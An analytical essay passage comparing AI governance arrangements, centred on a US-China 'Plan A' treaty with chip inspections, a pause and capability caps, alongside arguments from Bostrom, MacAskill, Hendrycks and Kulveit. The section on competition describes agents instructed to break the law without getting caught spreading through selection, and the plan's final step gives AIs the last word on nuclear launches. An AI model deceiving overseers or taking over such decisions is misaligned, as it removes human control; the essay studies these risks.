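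Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains how the deal comes about in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A series of alarming models convinces the American government that it is losing control, and a wise president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The scenario simply assumes that America makes good decisions, but other countries pursue their own interests. The plan then runs roughly as follows:

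1. Both countries locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and put them in data centres that the other side can inspect.
2. They pause the training of new models while they negotiate.
3. Companies resume training under a limit on capabilities, which both governments raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts and use those models for alignment research.
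5. Around 2040, once they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons.

Each country would also lose chips if the deal collapsed. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would put its new data centres in Canada, and America would put its own in Mongolia. After a collapse, each would destroy its own chips there to keep the other from seizing them.

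Plan A is much clearer about how to punish a breach than about how to decide what counts as one. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* quotes a passage in which governments ban a practice that is "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". If America had 40% of the clout, China 35% and all other countries together 25%, China would lose every dispute in which the others sided with America, so it would have little reason to join. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that research transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

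That may be true, but it makes the threat of destruction harder to manage. The same critic points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch. A warning about a dangerous AI would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree, so a government might mistake an honest alarm for an attack on its economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the inspections are not really "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes.

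### Power and mistakes

If a single decision-maker goes wrong, everyone suffers the consequences. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when one state adopts a ruinous policy: other states overtake it, some of its people leave, better ideas arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to places that do things differently. None of this would help under a bad singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the world level, and better surveillance might make it permanent. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it.

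MacAskill thinks anyone who gained total power would probably have mistaken moral views. He told Wiblin that the people who reach such positions are not a random sample, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. Even a decent ruler would have less reason to reconsider their values, because people improve their values partly by dealing with equals. He grants that wanting very few actors in charge during a dangerous period is "not an insane view".

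How a body makes decisions matters, as well as how many bodies there are. Suppose an authority has to make ten irreversible decisions. If one person with a 10% chance of error on each decision makes them all, the chance of at least one mistake is 65%. If five people with independent 10% error rates decide each one by majority vote, the chance falls to about 8%. A single body can therefore keep much of the benefit of many opinions, as long as its members think independently and can vote against the chair.

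Legitimacy is harder to fix. Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, but only those two countries would start with seats on the treaty council. *Introducing Plan A* describes other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for benefits. They might accept this in an emergency, but they would have had little say in an arrangement meant to last for decades.

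Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by pointing to the alternative. They write that if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that a two-member council is safer than a standard that many governments enforce separately.

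Plan A calls for publishing nearly all AI research to spread power. *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects under this policy, compared with about 14% under the strictest secrecy. The plan accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that outsiders can correct regulators only if they can see the evidence.

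Governments would also be able to see how the public uses AI. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* reports that the plan would limit full privacy to at most 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, while 100 billion could run without that guarantee, a ratio of one to a million. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules mainly concern specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. But most people use AI through data centres, where the privacy problem lies. A commenter on the critical post worried more generally that governments able to carry out a plan that disperses power could also carry out a version that keeps the power for themselves.

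### Who creates the single decision-maker?

To create a world authority, many governments would have to agree that it was needed and on what it should do and whom it should bind. Each would be applying a standard that the others shared, but this doesn't show that a shared standard would be enough to steer AI.

Even if a shared standard is needed to create a single decision-maker, the decision-maker may still be necessary afterward. Governments might share a standard just long enough to sign a treaty, and need the treaty body because they expect to be tempted to abandon the standard later. A single decision-maker can also form without a standard shared by all parties. Bostrom describes a singleton that forms when one agency gains a decisive technological lead and stops the rest from catching up. Such an agency would need its own staff to cooperate, but not its rivals.

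The argument does work against a treaty body that has no power of its own. The proposed council would rely on American and Chinese inspectors, sanctions and, in the end, armed forces. If either country stopped accepting the standard, the council could do little about it. *Introducing Plan A* cites the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its part in it, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years before the United States left. Such bodies need the standard after their founding as well as before it, though it isn't enough by itself.

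### If competition sets the direction

Some people doubt that anybody can steer AI development, because competition selects the AI systems that survive. Hendrycks (2023) made an early and influential argument for this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection can operate wherever designs vary, later designs resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Deceptive agents can spread this way even if nobody sets out to build one.

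Small advantages compound over generations. If careless agents begin as 1% of the total and spread 10% faster per generation than careful ones, they will be the majority after 49 generations. With a 1% advantage, this takes 462 generations. If fines make carelessness a disadvantage, careless agents remain a minority.

As the last case shows, the argument does not rule out steering, because a rule that applies to every competitor changes which designs win. Hendrycks himself recommends regulation and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is strongest against a standard that only conscientious developers follow, since he expects their altruistic agents to lose to less altruistic ones.

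A more recent version of the pessimistic case doesn't assume that machines are selfish. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. As AI replaces that work, institutions could drift away from human interests even if no AI attempts a takeover. A world government could drift too if it no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers.

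MacAskill (2026) is more hopeful about design. He says that a handful of people inside AI companies currently decide their models' character, which suggests that they still have a choice despite selection. Dog breeders likewise produced gentle animals by choosing which ones could reproduce, but breeders don't risk losing their business to whoever breeds the fiercest dog. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits both views, since the company was free to hold the model back but lost ground to competitors by doing so.

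Plan A tries to change the competition between companies. Companies have a reason to research models whose reasoning people can't read, because a rival might get there first. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that this reason would mostly disappear if every company could immediately see and copy the others' methods. That could work without anyone choosing which model should win. A single decision-maker could set such a rule for everyone, but people inside it would still compete to run it.

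### When each arrangement does better

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a single authority has a 3% chance each year of a mistake that destroys everything of value. Under a standard, each developer has a 1% chance of defecting, and outside monitors may or may not catch nine out of ten defections in time. The expected loss each year under the standard is:

| | One defector destroys everything | Each defector destroys a tenth of what is left |
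|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, no monitoring | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 developers, good monitoring | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 developers, no monitoring | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 developers, good monitoring | 9.5% | 1% |

The authority does better wherever the figure is above 3%. With five developers, the standard does better if either the monitoring is good or the damage is limited, but with a hundred it needs both. The calculation overstates how well the authority does because it ignores defectors who hide from it, and overstates how well the standard does because it ignores mistakes that all developers make together.

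People disagree most about the harm one defector could do. In a discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one participant traces the dispute with Krier, a critic of the plan, mainly to whether AI will become far more intelligent than people and transform the economy. Someone who doubts this has little reason to accept the dangers of central control.

The proposals also suit different circumstances:

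| | Capable developers | Harm from one defector | Ability to verify | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Best with a few | Must be limited, or preventable in time | Outsiders must notice most breaches | Lowest, unless everyone makes the same mistake |
| Joint project | Best if nearly all can join | High if anyone capable stays outside | Easy inside the project, hard outside it | High, because one design replaces many |
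| Treaty body | Can cover many while training needs many chips | Can be catastrophic if inspectors catch it early | Must find hidden chips and banned research | A needless halt delays benefits everywhere |
| Coalition of democracies | Best if its members have most of the capable ones | High if China keeps racing | Good among members, poor for China | High if the coalition wins the race |
| Plan A | Several companies under two governments | Limited while hidden projects stay small | Needs nearly all chips under inspection | High, especially when AIs take over final decisions |

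A coalition of democracies makes most sense if China refuses any agreement and the likely alternative is an American monopoly. If China will agree, the choice is between a long halt and Plan A. The AI Futures Project, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, would decide based on whether the deal would be stable and whether building more capable models early would help with safety. If the deal would last and those models would add more danger than help, a halt is better. If the deal would probably collapse within a decade or so, Plan A is meant to use the time before it does.

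The best arrangement can change as technology spreads. Five developers with good monitors may manage with a shared standard today, but if the same capability fits on 16 chips in six years, there could be far more than a hundred developers. It would then be too late to create a single authority, because its inspectors would no longer know where to look.
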